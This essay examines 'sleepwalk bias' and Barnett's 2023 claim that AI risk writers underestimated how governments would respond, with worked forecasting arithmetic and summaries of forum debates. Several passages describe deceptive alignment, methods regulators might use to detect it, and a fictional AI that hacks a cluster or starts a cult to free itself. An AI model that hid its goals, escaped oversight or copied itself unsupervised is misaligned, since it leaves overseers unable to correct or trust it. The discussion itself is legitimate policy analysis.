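# Sleepwalk bias: do AI risk thinkers underestimate society's response?

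## What sleepwalk bias is and why it might arise

Sleepwalk bias is a proposed tendency, when forecasting, to overestimate how often people will fail to act against a foreseeable disaster. The philosopher Stefan Schubert coined the term in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced technology. He wrote about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future (existential risks) in general, and mentioned AI only once. Barnett (2023) later made a similar criticism of writers on AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*.

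Sleepwalk bias is a forecaster's mistaken expectation that others will sleepwalk, meaning that they will ignore a coming threat. For example, an observer who wrongly expects a government to ignore a coming flood has this bias.

One of Schubert's examples is Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Other writers predicted environmental disasters and severe shortages of resources. In the 1990s many people feared the year-2000 bug, which arose because older software stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Schubert thinks that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked to prevent it with "determination and ingenuity". Programmers, for instance, spent years repairing software before 2000.

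He does not argue the cases in detail, and they are harder to use as evidence than they look, because the predicted harm fails to appear both when a disaster is averted and when the alarm was false. As the economist Alex Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. One critic of his work cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an exaggeration. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut ozone-depleting chemicals, was part of the reason the harm never came. Only averted disasters support Schubert's claim, because someone who raises a false alarm has misjudged the hazard but may have judged people's response correctly.

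### Why forecasters might make the mistake

Schubert offers two main causes. One is that extending a rising line on a graph is much easier than working out who will notice the trend, what they will try and whether it will work, so forecasters tend to just extend the line.

The other is a confusion between predictions and warnings. A prediction, in his usage, is what the speaker would bet on, all things considered. A warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless people act. "The reservoir will run dry" could be either, and speakers switch between the two meanings. If the town then rations water and the reservoir lasts, the sentence was a sound warning but a bad prediction.

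Speakers may also have a motive for choosing the stronger form. If everyone knows that somebody will act, "disaster follows if nobody acts" gives people little reason to act themselves, whereas "disaster is likely" gives them more. Such a forecast is self-defeating, because people's reactions make it less likely to come true, and the forecaster may be quite content with that. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's post, applies the point to climate scientists, who often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. If they publicly allowed for society's response, they might remove the worry that drives it. This is a plausible guess about motives, but the essay gives no data for it.

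Schubert's earlier post, *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, describes a related habit. People who want action on crime or inequality tend to claim that the problem has got worse, because a loss moves an audience more than a missed gain does and because listeners expect the trend to continue. Schubert thought most of them persuade themselves first. When a reader doubted that such rhetoric was the main source of public pessimism, he replied that he was not sure either and would like to see empirical work. The causes of sleepwalk bias are also uncertain, and he reports no experiments on them.

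### A worked example

Suppose that experts agree on two figures. If nobody acts, a disaster has a 60% chance of happening; if people act, it has a 10% chance. Write *a* for the chance that people act. The overall risk is then

0.6 × (1 − *a*) + 0.1 × *a* = 0.6 − 0.5*a*

If *a* is really 0.8, the risk is 20%. A forecaster who accepts both expert figures but assumes that *a* is 0.2 will say 50%. The extra 30 percentage points come entirely from underestimating how people will respond. Someone else who says "60%" may have no bias and simply be giving a warning. A high estimate therefore doesn't show sleepwalk bias unless we also know what response the speaker assumed.

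How much the mistake matters depends on how much action reduces the risk. If action only cut the risk from 60% to 50%, the same misjudgement of *a* would add 6 points instead of 30. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about whether society will act and still be nearly right about the danger. It helps to separate attention (whether people notice a risk), action (whether they do something about it) and adequacy (whether they do enough).

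So far the forecast has had no effect on anyone. Now suppose the forecaster publishes a figure *p* and people react to it. In one version, the chance of action *a* equals *p*. In another, people are certain to act if *p* is 50% or more, and otherwise do nothing.

| Published forecast | Resulting risk if *a* = *p* | Resulting risk if people act only at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
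| 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 35% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% |

When *a* = *p*, a forecast comes true only if *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives 40%. If a forecaster starts at 60%, the risk falls to 30%. Correcting the forecast to 30% raises the risk to 45%, and correcting it to 45% lowers the risk to 37.5%. Each correction is half the size of the last, so the forecasts converge on 40%. *Reflexive Prediction*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, recalled that this kind of regress had once led people to believe that correct public forecasts of social events might be impossible.

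Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry back at least to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis on economic forecasting. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that the result required only continuity, meaning that small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the outcome. If outcomes are plotted against forecasts, the curve must then cross the line where the two are equal. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that at least one correct forecast exists in most self-defeating cases.

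The threshold version breaks the condition. Any published forecast below 50% leaves the risk at 60%, and any forecast of 50% or more lowers it to 10%, so no published forecast is accurate. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still do well on average by choosing the announcement at random, even when reactions jump. Here that would mean announcing just under 50% with probability 0.8 and exactly 50% with probability 0.2. Disaster would then follow in half of all cases (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), in line with forecasts of about 50%. But the risk in any single case would be 60% or 10%, never 50%, so accuracy on average is of little use for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Perdomo also warns that such forecasts can match the averages while explaining none of the variation.

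A simpler solution is to publish the forecast without action (60%), the forecast with action (10%), and an estimate of how likely action is. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends such conditional forecasts, and suggests that people disagree widely about AI risk partly because they assume different responses by companies and governments without saying so.

### When people do sleepwalk

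On 24 April 2016, after readers had raised objections, Schubert added five conditions under which he thought real sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it. He names the 2008 financial crisis and "possibly AGI", artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.
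3. People can see the danger, but it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns. His example is climate change.
4. Conflict gets in the way, as in the First World War, or free-riding does, where each party gains by leaving the work to others, as with climate change.
5. The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

Poor visibility is the only condition he applied to AI, and he did so tentatively. Speed, conflict and technical difficulty could clearly matter for AI too, but he did not discuss them in relation to it. In the worked example, the first four conditions mostly lower *a*. Technical difficulty can leave *a* unchanged and raise the 10% risk that remains after people have acted. "Sleepwalking" is an odd word for that case, since people try hard to prevent the harm and fail.

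Schubert also guessed that forecasters expect too similar an amount of sleepwalking from one danger to the next. He thought this sometimes leads them to underestimate it, though they overestimate it more often. Each existential risk therefore needs its own estimate of the likely response.

He claimed only that the idea gives one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, which other considerations may outweigh. People who study existential risk might share the bias, but they might also have overcome it or even overcorrected for it. He also thought it dangerous to let the idea weaken efforts against such risks, because optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too. In the table, where *a* = *p*, a reassuring forecast of 20% produces a risk of 50%.

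### Counterexamples and a missing sample

One reader of Schubert's post replied with examples of the opposite error, overestimating society's response. The crisis of 1914 unfolded over more than a month, which might have seemed long enough for diplomats to settle it. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, yet its crew launched lifeboats with empty seats. Before 2008, traders could believe that central banks had solved the problem of recessions.

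Schubert asked in reply whether these were cases of people sleepwalking or of observers wrongly predicting that people would act. The distinction is fair, because he never denied that sleepwalking occurs, only that it occurs as often as people expect. A disaster that nobody stopped is therefore no evidence against him until someone shows what the forecasts were. But the distinction doesn't answer the whole list. A trader who took risks because the authorities seemed to have recessions under control overestimated their response, and errors like that count against Schubert's view, though neither side produced forecasts from the time.

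Another reader raised the deeper problem that a proper test needs a representative sample of past predictions and warnings. Schubert could name disasters that people averted, and critics could name climate change, where decades of warnings did not prevent the damage. People disagreed even about that case, over whether the disaster had "happened" or was still under way. A fair test would require choosing warnings without regard to their outcomes, then recording what response each author expected and what people actually did. Neither Schubert nor his critics had such a list, so the claim that forecasters err *on average* towards sleepwalking remains a reasonable hunch.

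Schubert's claim is still much safer than the "law of slow-moving disasters" of Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*. Adams held that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming, and cited famine, nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the American national debt. Readers disputed his examples. Thomas Malthus had said that food would run out if population grew without limit, which he did not think inevitable, so Adams had mistaken a warning for a prediction. The Cold War included several near-launches of nuclear weapons, so avoiding nuclear war looks at least as much like luck as foresight. The American deficit was shrinking, but the debt was still growing. A single clear failure is enough to refute such a law, and tobacco is one, since worldwide deaths from smoking kept rising for decades after doctors had established the danger. Schubert claims only a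 tendency, which such cases don't refute, and he pointed out this difference himself.

### The pandemic as a trial run

Sammy Martin, another LessWrong writer, independently reached much the same idea during the first months of Covid-19. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Martin (2020) called it the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to", a phrase from Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero*. He argued that governments and individuals react to imminent danger more strongly than he and many others had believed, but that the reaction does not last once the threat recedes.

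His evidence was a set of failed forecasts. On 1 March 2020, Wei Dai, a prominent member of the forum, expected between 190 and 760 million deaths; a few months later, the forecasting firm Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million at only 1%. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Martin conceded that early estimates of how many patients would need hospital care had been too high. That explains part of the excess pessimism, but not the wrong predictions about infections or about which measures governments would dare to impose.

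This is better evidence than Schubert's examples, because the forecasts have dates and are directly about people's behaviour. But Martin looked specifically for pessimistic forecasts that had failed. He also reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. Good forecasters therefore seem to have avoided the mistake.

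Martin also did not think a strong reaction would always be enough. He found advance planning as weak as he had feared, and called the effect a brake against the very worst outcomes. He thought the late measures would have worked perfectly if each infected person had passed the virus to only 1.5 or 2 others, but would have been hopeless if the number had been 8. He imagined a slow AI takeoff, in which AI systems become vastly more capable over a couple of years. In this scenario, most people ignore the warnings until a sudden panic brings bans and restrictions, which might come just before the crisis or too late.

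One reader noted that staying at home protects the person who does it, so the pandemic did not test whether people will make sacrifices that mainly benefit others. Another feared that a last-minute restriction on AI would not hold for long, because better algorithms would soon let developers get around it.

The reader who raised the point about staying at home also thought the forum's real failure was that its members hadn't expected other people to reach the same conclusions a little later. Schubert, who joined the discussion, connected sleepwalk bias with what the social theorist Jon Elster calls the "younger sibling syndrome", the habit of thinking other people less able to deliberate than oneself. He also passed on an economist friend's remark that economists often make the opposite mistake, using models in which people take full account of the future.

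### Biases towards too little worry

Several better-known biases lead people to worry too little about catastrophes. Optimism bias makes people think they are less exposed to misfortune than their peers. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) note in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that the availability heuristic, judging by whatever comes easily to mind, can work in either direction. Repeated headlines about doom may inflate fear of AI, while the lack of any remembered extinction may lead people to underestimate risks without precedent. Tabarrok adds that politics contributes too, because voters reward politicians for dealing with emergencies but hardly notice the ones they prevent.

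None of this directly cancels sleepwalk bias, because most of it concerns mistakes made by people other than the forecaster. If voters and ministers are too relaxed, *a* is low, and a forecaster with sleepwalk bias believes it is even lower than it is. The biases offset each other only when the same forecaster has both. In the worked example, a forecaster who thought the disaster only 22.5% likely without action, and who also assumed that *a* was 0.2, would reach the correct figure of 20% by making two mistakes.

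## Barnett's 2023 argument that the AI risk community got society wrong

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, published "My thoughts on the social response to AI risk" on 1 November 2023. He posted it on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of his readers belonged to the AI risk community, the researchers and writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI, and he was telling them that they had misjudged everyone else. His argument has four steps:

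1. Many stories about AI catastrophe take for granted that society will ignore the danger or do little about it. Barnett named this premise the "assumption of an inattentive humanity".
2. The events of 2023 showed that the premise is false.
3. Governments will therefore probably handle some parts of the problem by default, meaning without further effort from the AI risk community.
4. The community should therefore work on the problems that others will neglect, and on making regulation good, instead of campaigning for regulation to exist.

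### Who assumed an inattentive humanity?

Barnett thought most writers made the assumption without stating it, so he looked for texts that stated it openly. The clearest is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. In *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you* (2013), Yudkowsky criticised people who expect some striking event to make everyone see the truth and support the right policy. One of his examples was the hope that, as AI improves, everyone will start to take its safety seriously. He predicted that the public would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, that the same tiny group would keep worrying, and that people in power would use the event to argue for policies they already favoured.

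Yudkowsky's evidence came from economics. The US Federal Reserve had created a great deal of money after the financial crisis and inflation had stayed low, yet members of Congress kept worrying about inflation. If politicians could not learn from such a clear case, he saw little hope for AI. Readers replied that the Wright brothers and Sputnik had turned sceptics into believers almost at once. One reader expected AI researchers and other elites to see human-level AI coming and to try in good faith to limit the harm. So even in 2013, not everyone in the community shared Yudkowsky's view.

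Barnett also cited *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), which is weaker evidence. Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. He concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, because experts would dispute every sign until very near the end. He added that even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew two years later.

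This is mainly a claim about when people will agree that AGI is close, and governments can regulate AI without agreeing on that. But Yudkowsky also said that no alarm would make action socially acceptable. By late 2023, worrying about AI in public had become quite respectable, so Barnett's criticism seems fair on that point.

The most disputed passage comes from a 2011 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team finds some deep insights, works on them alone and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI's intelligence then explodes within weeks or hours. Barnett noted that society would have no reason to regulate AI beforehand in that scenario, since AI would remain a matter for academics and hobbyists. He thought the scenario now looked very unlikely, at least as Yudkowsky literally described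 it.

One LessWrong reader replied that Yudkowsky had not been making a prediction about society. This reader said the debate was about whether AGI needs one or two big insights or many small ones, and that Yudkowsky had explicitly set aside the question of who would build it. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had stressed a few people with a secret idea and ordinary hardware, whereas investors now valued individual AI companies at around $100 billion. A third still expected takeoff to last only months or weeks, but conceded that Yudkowsky was wrong if he had predicted hobbyists with no outsized impact.

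The passage is poor evidence of sleepwalk bias on either reading. If Yudkowsky was only describing what a machine could do, he predicted nothing about the public. If he meant the scenario literally, he expected nobody to respond because he thought the danger would develop quickly and stay hidden until its last week. That is a belief about the technology, and he may have been wrong about it without misjudging people.

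Barnett's most vivid example is a speculative story in Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022). In the story's 2030s, hackers publish a drug company's AI model, and somebody uses it to make a pathogen that kills about 1,000 people. Another model tries to start a cult to free itself, and a medical AI hacks a computing cluster. The public forgets such incidents as quickly as it forgets oil spills. Legislators pass no major law after the pathogen deaths, and the news turns to other topics within a week.

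Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills, and that one spill does not normally make them fear a wave of others. He thought harm from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes much more powerful every year would alarm them far more.

However, Barnett left out an important part of the story. Hobbhahn also describes a large public demand for regulation, like the demand for bank regulation after 2008, and governments respond with laws that achieve almost nothing. For example, a bill to check AI systems for basic failures before release grows into a package that also covers inequality, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. Schubert's objection counts against the forgotten pathogen, but hardly against the useless laws, because there society does pay attention and act, though inadequately. The events of 2023 came too early to show whether Hobbhahn was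 right about the laws.

The 2013 essay is therefore the best of Barnett's examples. A few texts by two authors can't show what "many" stories assumed, but his readers gave the claim some support. A commenter called JWS pointed out that two well-known models for forecasting AI progress, both from the funder Open Philanthropy, had no variable for political reaction. Another reader, who rejected much of Barnett's advice, agreed that much of the community, themselves included, had been wrong about how much regulation would come and how soon.

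### What changed in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May, prominent AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later, as Barnett published his post, representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park for a British summit on AI safety.

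The order was modest. Companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any open-source model had used. Much of the rest required government departments to write reports, and the order contained no licensing scheme. Barnett at first thought, from the White House's summary, that it hardly dealt with the issues that mattered, but he changed his mind when he read the full text. One LessWrong commenter thought the order mattered mainly because it brought terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into government documents, which would make later rules easier to write.

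Barnett was confident mostly because all this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had almost no effect on the economy. He expected a much stronger response once the stakes were higher. He also thought progress in language models had prompted the response so far, more than any special push by effective altruists. That is less certain, because the pause letter and the extinction statement both came from organisations that campaign on AI risk.

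Some members of the community were surprised. Aaron Bergman asked whether he was crazy to think that, in 2018, a federal response at least this good relative to AI progress would have seemed only about 1% likely. David Manheim agreed, provided that no fast takeoff was near and that safe AI was possible at all, though he still thought failure very possible. Peter Wildeford said that AI was advancing faster than expected, but that the policy response was also much better than expected. Schubert said that if people really rated the outcome as that unlikely, their models had been "seriously wrong" and they should rethink the issues thoroughly.

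How much a surprise should change someone's mind depends on what the rival view predicted. Sammy Martin, who had found the same bias in forecasts about the pandemic, placed the world of late 2023 at about the 60th percentile of his own expectations, so he would have given a result at least this good roughly a 40% chance. Suppose someone in 2018 thought Bergman's outlook was nine times as likely to be right as Martin's. The result was 40 times as probable on Martin's outlook as on Bergman's, so the odds on Martin's outlook move from 1:9 to 40:9, a probability of about 82%.

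But Bergman was estimating in 2023 what he ought to have thought in 2018, and he chose federal policy as the measure after it had gone well. If the 2018 figure without hindsight was 5%, the same calculation gives odds of 8:9, or about 47%. Schubert's inference is strong against people who thought a serious response almost impossible, but much weaker against ordinary pessimists. It also concerns only attention and action, and a response can exceed all expectations and still be too small.

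### Why the community might have got it wrong

JWS blamed the libertarian politics of many people in the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist scene, the social world around LessWrong. In JWS's view, they had a low opinion of government and so expected it to do nothing. Barnett said he broadly shared that background but found the inference odd. His own distrust of government led him to expect that it would regulate any frightening new technology, though often badly.

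JWS also thought the community had taken an old Yudkowsky essay, "Politics is the Mind-Killer", as a reason to avoid politics altogether. Another reader objected that the essay's position is quite measured. Other suggested causes were that people treated AI risk as a purely technical problem and that they expected a fast takeoff, which would make government policy irrelevant.

Martin's explanation was psychological. By 2021, AI's potential to transform the world seemed obvious to people in the community, yet governments did nothing. The community concluded that governments were incapable of dealing with such risks. Martin thought officials had not yet understood the evidence and would act in some way once they did, though not necessarily well.

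Nobody tested these explanations, but they fit different texts. Fast takeoff explains the basement scenario. It can't explain Hobbhahn's story, which unfolds over decades, or the 2013 essay, in which people fail to react even as AI visibly improves. Explaining those two requires something closer to Martin's account, or simply a distrust of politics.

### What governments might handle by default

Barnett's test case was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals. He had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies Habryka still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka's answer was any system of tests that deceptive alignment couldn't defeat. Barnett thought Habryka might be right if policymakers didn't worry about deception or if superficial tests quickly reassured them, but he doubted that either would happen.

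Barnett gave three reasons. People think ahead and frequently listen to well-informed experts. AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate and study failures. People also naturally care whether AI kills everyone. One reader added that the new British AI Safety Institute already planned to test for systems that deceive their operators, although nobody had observed deceptive alignment. The plan was good evidence that at least one government would worry about deception, but it could not show whether the tests would work.

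Barnett's argument depends mostly on AI progress being gradual. If dangerous abilities appeared suddenly, experts would have little evidence to show even a government that was willing to listen.

Barnett put a 60–90% probability on the United States adopting, before 2035, safety rules that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, arrives before then, his range rises to 75–94%. He gave several examples of what would count:

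- testing a model rigorously in a simulated environment;
- making it "drunk" by altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then questioning it;
- having a second model act as a lie detector;
- examining its internal workings for hidden motives;
- creating many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

He also opened a question about the forecast on Manifold, a prediction market. The forecast is about adoption, and Barnett did not claim that any of these methods was foolproof. If deception turned out to be extremely hard to detect, he expected researchers to demonstrate this by building deceptive models on purpose, and regulators to tighten the rules as the evidence grew. So he preferred policies that start modestly and adjust. His optimism therefore depends on the evidence arriving early enough for regulators to use it.

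### What he thought would still go wrong

Barnett did not expect AI policy to go especially well. His example of legislators taking a problem seriously and still getting the law wrong was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It banned people from bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, even when the copying itself broke no law. Some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography and so made computer systems less secure, while doing little to reduce piracy.

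He therefore worried less about neglect than about hasty rules based on poor models of the risk, which might reduce the danger slightly but have major downsides. He argued for careful messages and expert guidance over broad public campaigns, and was highly sceptical of a 2022 proposal to slow AI with deliberately "stupid" regulations.

When a reader asked which problems would *not* be solved by default, Barnett added long-term value drift to the post. The worry is that AI systems' values will gradually move away from those of people today. He suspected that the problem received little attention because the community thought even easier problems would need heroic effort. He was also sympathetic to AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument about how AI systems might evolve under competition. Society could plausibly neglect slow drift, since it may never cause an incident alarming enough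 to prompt a law.

### Do societies usually overregulate technology?

In April 2024 Barnett made a stronger claim in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of his short posts. He said that societies usually regulate technologies too heavily, and that he could hardly name a technology that was clearly underregulated. He expected the same for AI. In 2023 he had wanted to improve regulation, but he was now reluctant to push for more of it at all, because he thought that doing so would probably do harm. He also believed by then that AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) would probably be fairly easy, which made strict rules less valuable.

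The regulation of nuclear power and genetically modified crops supports Barnett's argument. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, yet many countries have banned new plants or made them slow and expensive to build. Many governments also heavily restricted genetically modified crops, despite little evidence that approved varieties harm people who eat them.

Fossil fuels are a clear counterexample. Governments have taken some action on climate change, but production continues and most users still don't pay the full cost of the damage. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested why the cases differ. The whole economy depends on fossil fuels, so replacing them is slow and costly. Genetically modified crops were new, and governments could restrict them without much immediate loss. Governments could also limit nuclear power by building fewer new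 plants while keeping the existing ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered Barnett other counterexamples: synthetic biology, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and AI itself. Greenblatt thought there was only about a 3% chance that someone would build an AI that year that could speed up AI research tenfold. He still thought this justified very strict security rules, because theft of such a system by a foreign power would be so damaging. Barnett asked why the biological research needed more regulation. Greenblatt could still be right even if most technologies are overregulated, because one underregulated technology with a catastrophic worst case may matter more than many overregulated ones with mild risks.

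If the commenter's explanation of the fossil fuel case is right, it is also a problem for Barnett's original argument. He expected rules to become stricter as companies deployed powerful AI widely. Wide deployment would give governments more evidence and more worried voters, but it would also make the economy more dependent on AI and restrictions more expensive. In Hobbhahn's story, the laws achieve so little partly because AI brings in so much money that regulators are afraid to interfere with it.

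## The rebuttals and Barnett's replies

Few critics of Barnett's post defended the old view that society would sleepwalk into danger, and several said that they too had been too pessimistic about governments. The critics mostly disputed his advice, because they thought the policies of 2023 had depended on the AI risk community, would achieve too little or would not last. Only the first of these objections seriously challenges his evidence that the community had been biased. Critics who raised the other two mostly accepted the bias but denied that correcting it should change much.

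### Who deserves credit for 2023?

A LessWrong commenter objected that the new policies had not "just happened". People had put huge effort into them, many of them from the wider AI safety community. The commenter concluded that organised efforts to govern AI can succeed and that the community should do more of the same, which is almost the opposite of Barnett's lesson. Another commenter thought most of the recent wins would not have happened without those efforts.

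In the stories that Barnett criticised, humanity fails to regulate AI unless researchers close to the community intervene dramatically. If the community's work produced the policies of 2023, nobody has yet seen how society responds without that work. Someone who warned that governments would do nothing unless the community pushed them, and then pushed them, gave a sound warning. But anyone who expected little to happen even with the community's efforts, as Yudkowsky did in 2013, was still wrong.

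To gauge how much the community contributed, Ulrik Horn pointed to a ranking of think tanks on AI in a comment on the EA Forum copy of Barnett's post. It placed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute above Chatham House, a much older and better-known institute. Siebe Rozendal looked up the method, which drew on a large pool of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers, and noticed that some fairly obscure institutes also ranked high. Horn agreed that nobody should base a big decision on the ranking.

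Rozendal's better argument was that years of work had given the worries some credibility, so when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, became concerned, they could read up on the arguments and speak openly. A LessWrong post, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, fits this account. It criticises the community for reaching the spring of 2023 with no plans for persuading the wider public, but acknowledges its great effort to reach experts in neighbouring fields.

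Barnett may be right that progress in language models prompted the response, but that doesn't answer Rozendal. Even if ChatGPT explains when ministers sought advice, the community's earlier work still shaped some of the advice they found. The British government needed outside help. *On the UK Summit* quotes the chair of the government's AI taskforce, who found only one full-time researcher on advanced AI in the department on arriving in June 2023. The taskforce could not match companies' salaries, so it recruited people who cared about the mission.

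Another commenter proposed China as a test, because the community's worries had less influence there. China issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. The 2023 rules required developers to check their training data and to "red-team" their models, which means trying to make them misbehave. The commenter allowed that Chinese officials might have taken this idea from safety researchers abroad, but thought it more likely that requiring such tests is common sense for a government. The EU's AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021, also came before extinction risk from AI was a mainstream concern.

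The same commenter pointed out the limits of the test. China's standard defined misbehaviour very differently and did not focus on catastrophes. Parts of Biden's executive order did seem to reflect fears of catastrophe. The commenter expected that, without the people who held those fears, the order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document about matters such as discrimination and privacy.

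The comparison suggests that governments regulate AI by default, though not necessarily to prevent takeover or extinction. Barnett replied that this independent interest in regulation was his point. But he had also suggested that governments might deal with deceptive alignment without the community's help, and the Chinese and European rules offer little support for that.

One reader did find traces of the larger worries in China. A 2018 white paper from a Chinese standards institute called for regulation of AI systems that "may constitute threats to humans", and a 2019 paper from a standards committee mentioned algorithms that improve themselves. More recent signs are stronger. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, describes Chinese tests of whether AI agents copy themselves onto other machines without human supervision. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution,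 the host reads from a speech in which Xi Jinping called for better safeguards against loss of control. A cynic might take this to mean loss of control over society, but the host thought that reading was incomplete.

These later signs can't show what China would have done on its own, because the ideas had already had years to spread there. The host asked a Chinese professor who works on AI safety whether people there read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about rapid AI progress. The professor said no, because it was "too political", which suggests that people there had at least heard of it.

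Barnett's prediction market on American rules to uncover deception can't settle the dispute either. A critic pointed out that it forecasts what will happen, not what would happen without the community. Suppose the true chance of such rules is 80%. An accurate market would show 80% whether the chance without the community was 75% or 20%. At 75%, the community's members could safely work on something else, but at 20%, they would be abandoning most of what they could achieve.

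Barnett answered that it was fairly pointless to predict a world without intervention, since the community would almost certainly intervene. That reasoning is sensible for choosing a bet, but his advice about where the community could do less depends on what would happen without its intervention. The critic tried to estimate this indirectly by forecasting what Evan Hubinger, a researcher on deceptive alignment, would believe in 2030 about a world without the community's work. Barnett preferred to predict laws rather than opinions. The critic also argued that speeding up a law can be valuable even if governments would have passed it eventually, because it leaves more time to correct mistakes.

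### What if alignment is very hard?

Barnett had himself raised the objection that the world might act aggressively and still barely change the chance of extinction, because alignment might be too hard for any "normal" amount of regulation. He saw no strong evidence for that view. Greg Colbourn replied on the EA Forum that there was no strong evidence *against* it, since he thought catastrophe was the default outcome of building AGI. He said people were accepting a risk of about 10% from AGI, at least 1,000 times what they accept from nuclear power. It worried him that a moratorium had not been up for discussion at Bletchley.

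The earlier numerical example makes the force of this clear. If action cuts the risk only from 60% to 50%, and *a* is again the chance that people act, the overall risk is

0.6 × (1 − *a*) + 0.5 × *a* = 0.6 − 0.1*a*

A forecaster who thinks *a* is 0.8 gets 52%, and one who thinks it is 0.2 gets 58%. If the second forecaster gave up sleepwalk bias and raised *a* to 0.8, their estimate would fall by only six percentage points.

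One LessWrong commenter argued, roughly, that engineers on a dangerous project can normally explain how their system works and predict the effects of changing it, but that nobody could do this for advanced AI. Until that changed, the commenter said, "little short of a Stop" would be very reassuring. The commenter found the policies of 2023 slightly encouraging, but only because they made it a bit more likely that governments would eventually halt AI development altogether.

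The arithmetic helps to explain why someone might judge policies this way. Suppose the example also included a possible halt that cuts the risk to 5%. With an 80% chance of ordinary regulation and a 20% chance of no action, the risk is 52%. With a 70% chance of ordinary regulation, a 10% chance of a halt and a 20% chance of no action, it is 47.5%. The 10% chance of a halt therefore lowers the risk by 4.5 points, almost as much as the 6 points gained by raising the chance of ordinary regulation from 20% to 80%.

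Barnett conceded that his disagreement with proposals to pause AI often stemmed from views about how hard alignment is, rather than how society would respond. The commenter suspected that differing views on alignment also explained much of the disagreement about how attentive and competent humanity is. The executive order looks like an encouraging start to someone who thinks modest rules can work, and nearly irrelevant to someone who thinks they can't.

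JWS made a related point about bad laws. If powerful AI is close and alignment is hard, a clumsy law does nothing to avert the disaster. If there is more time and alignment is fairly easy, a law that backfires may be a bigger danger than misaligned AI. So Barnett's worry about hasty regulation also depends on how soon he expects powerful AI and how hard he thinks alignment is.

One reason Barnett gives for that view, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is that judging an action is usually easier than producing it. People should therefore be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves behaves badly, and train it not to. They could then use that AI to help align a smarter one, and so on. The argument is plausible where bad behaviour is visible, but much weaker for deceptive alignment.

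### Could regulators test for deception?

One LessWrong commenter liked the executive order and was surprised that governments were heading in the right direction, but thought good rules on testing for deceptive alignment were somewhat unlikely because the necessary tools did not exist. The commenter said that without much better methods for reading a model's internal workings, catching even the easier cases would require burdensome tests.

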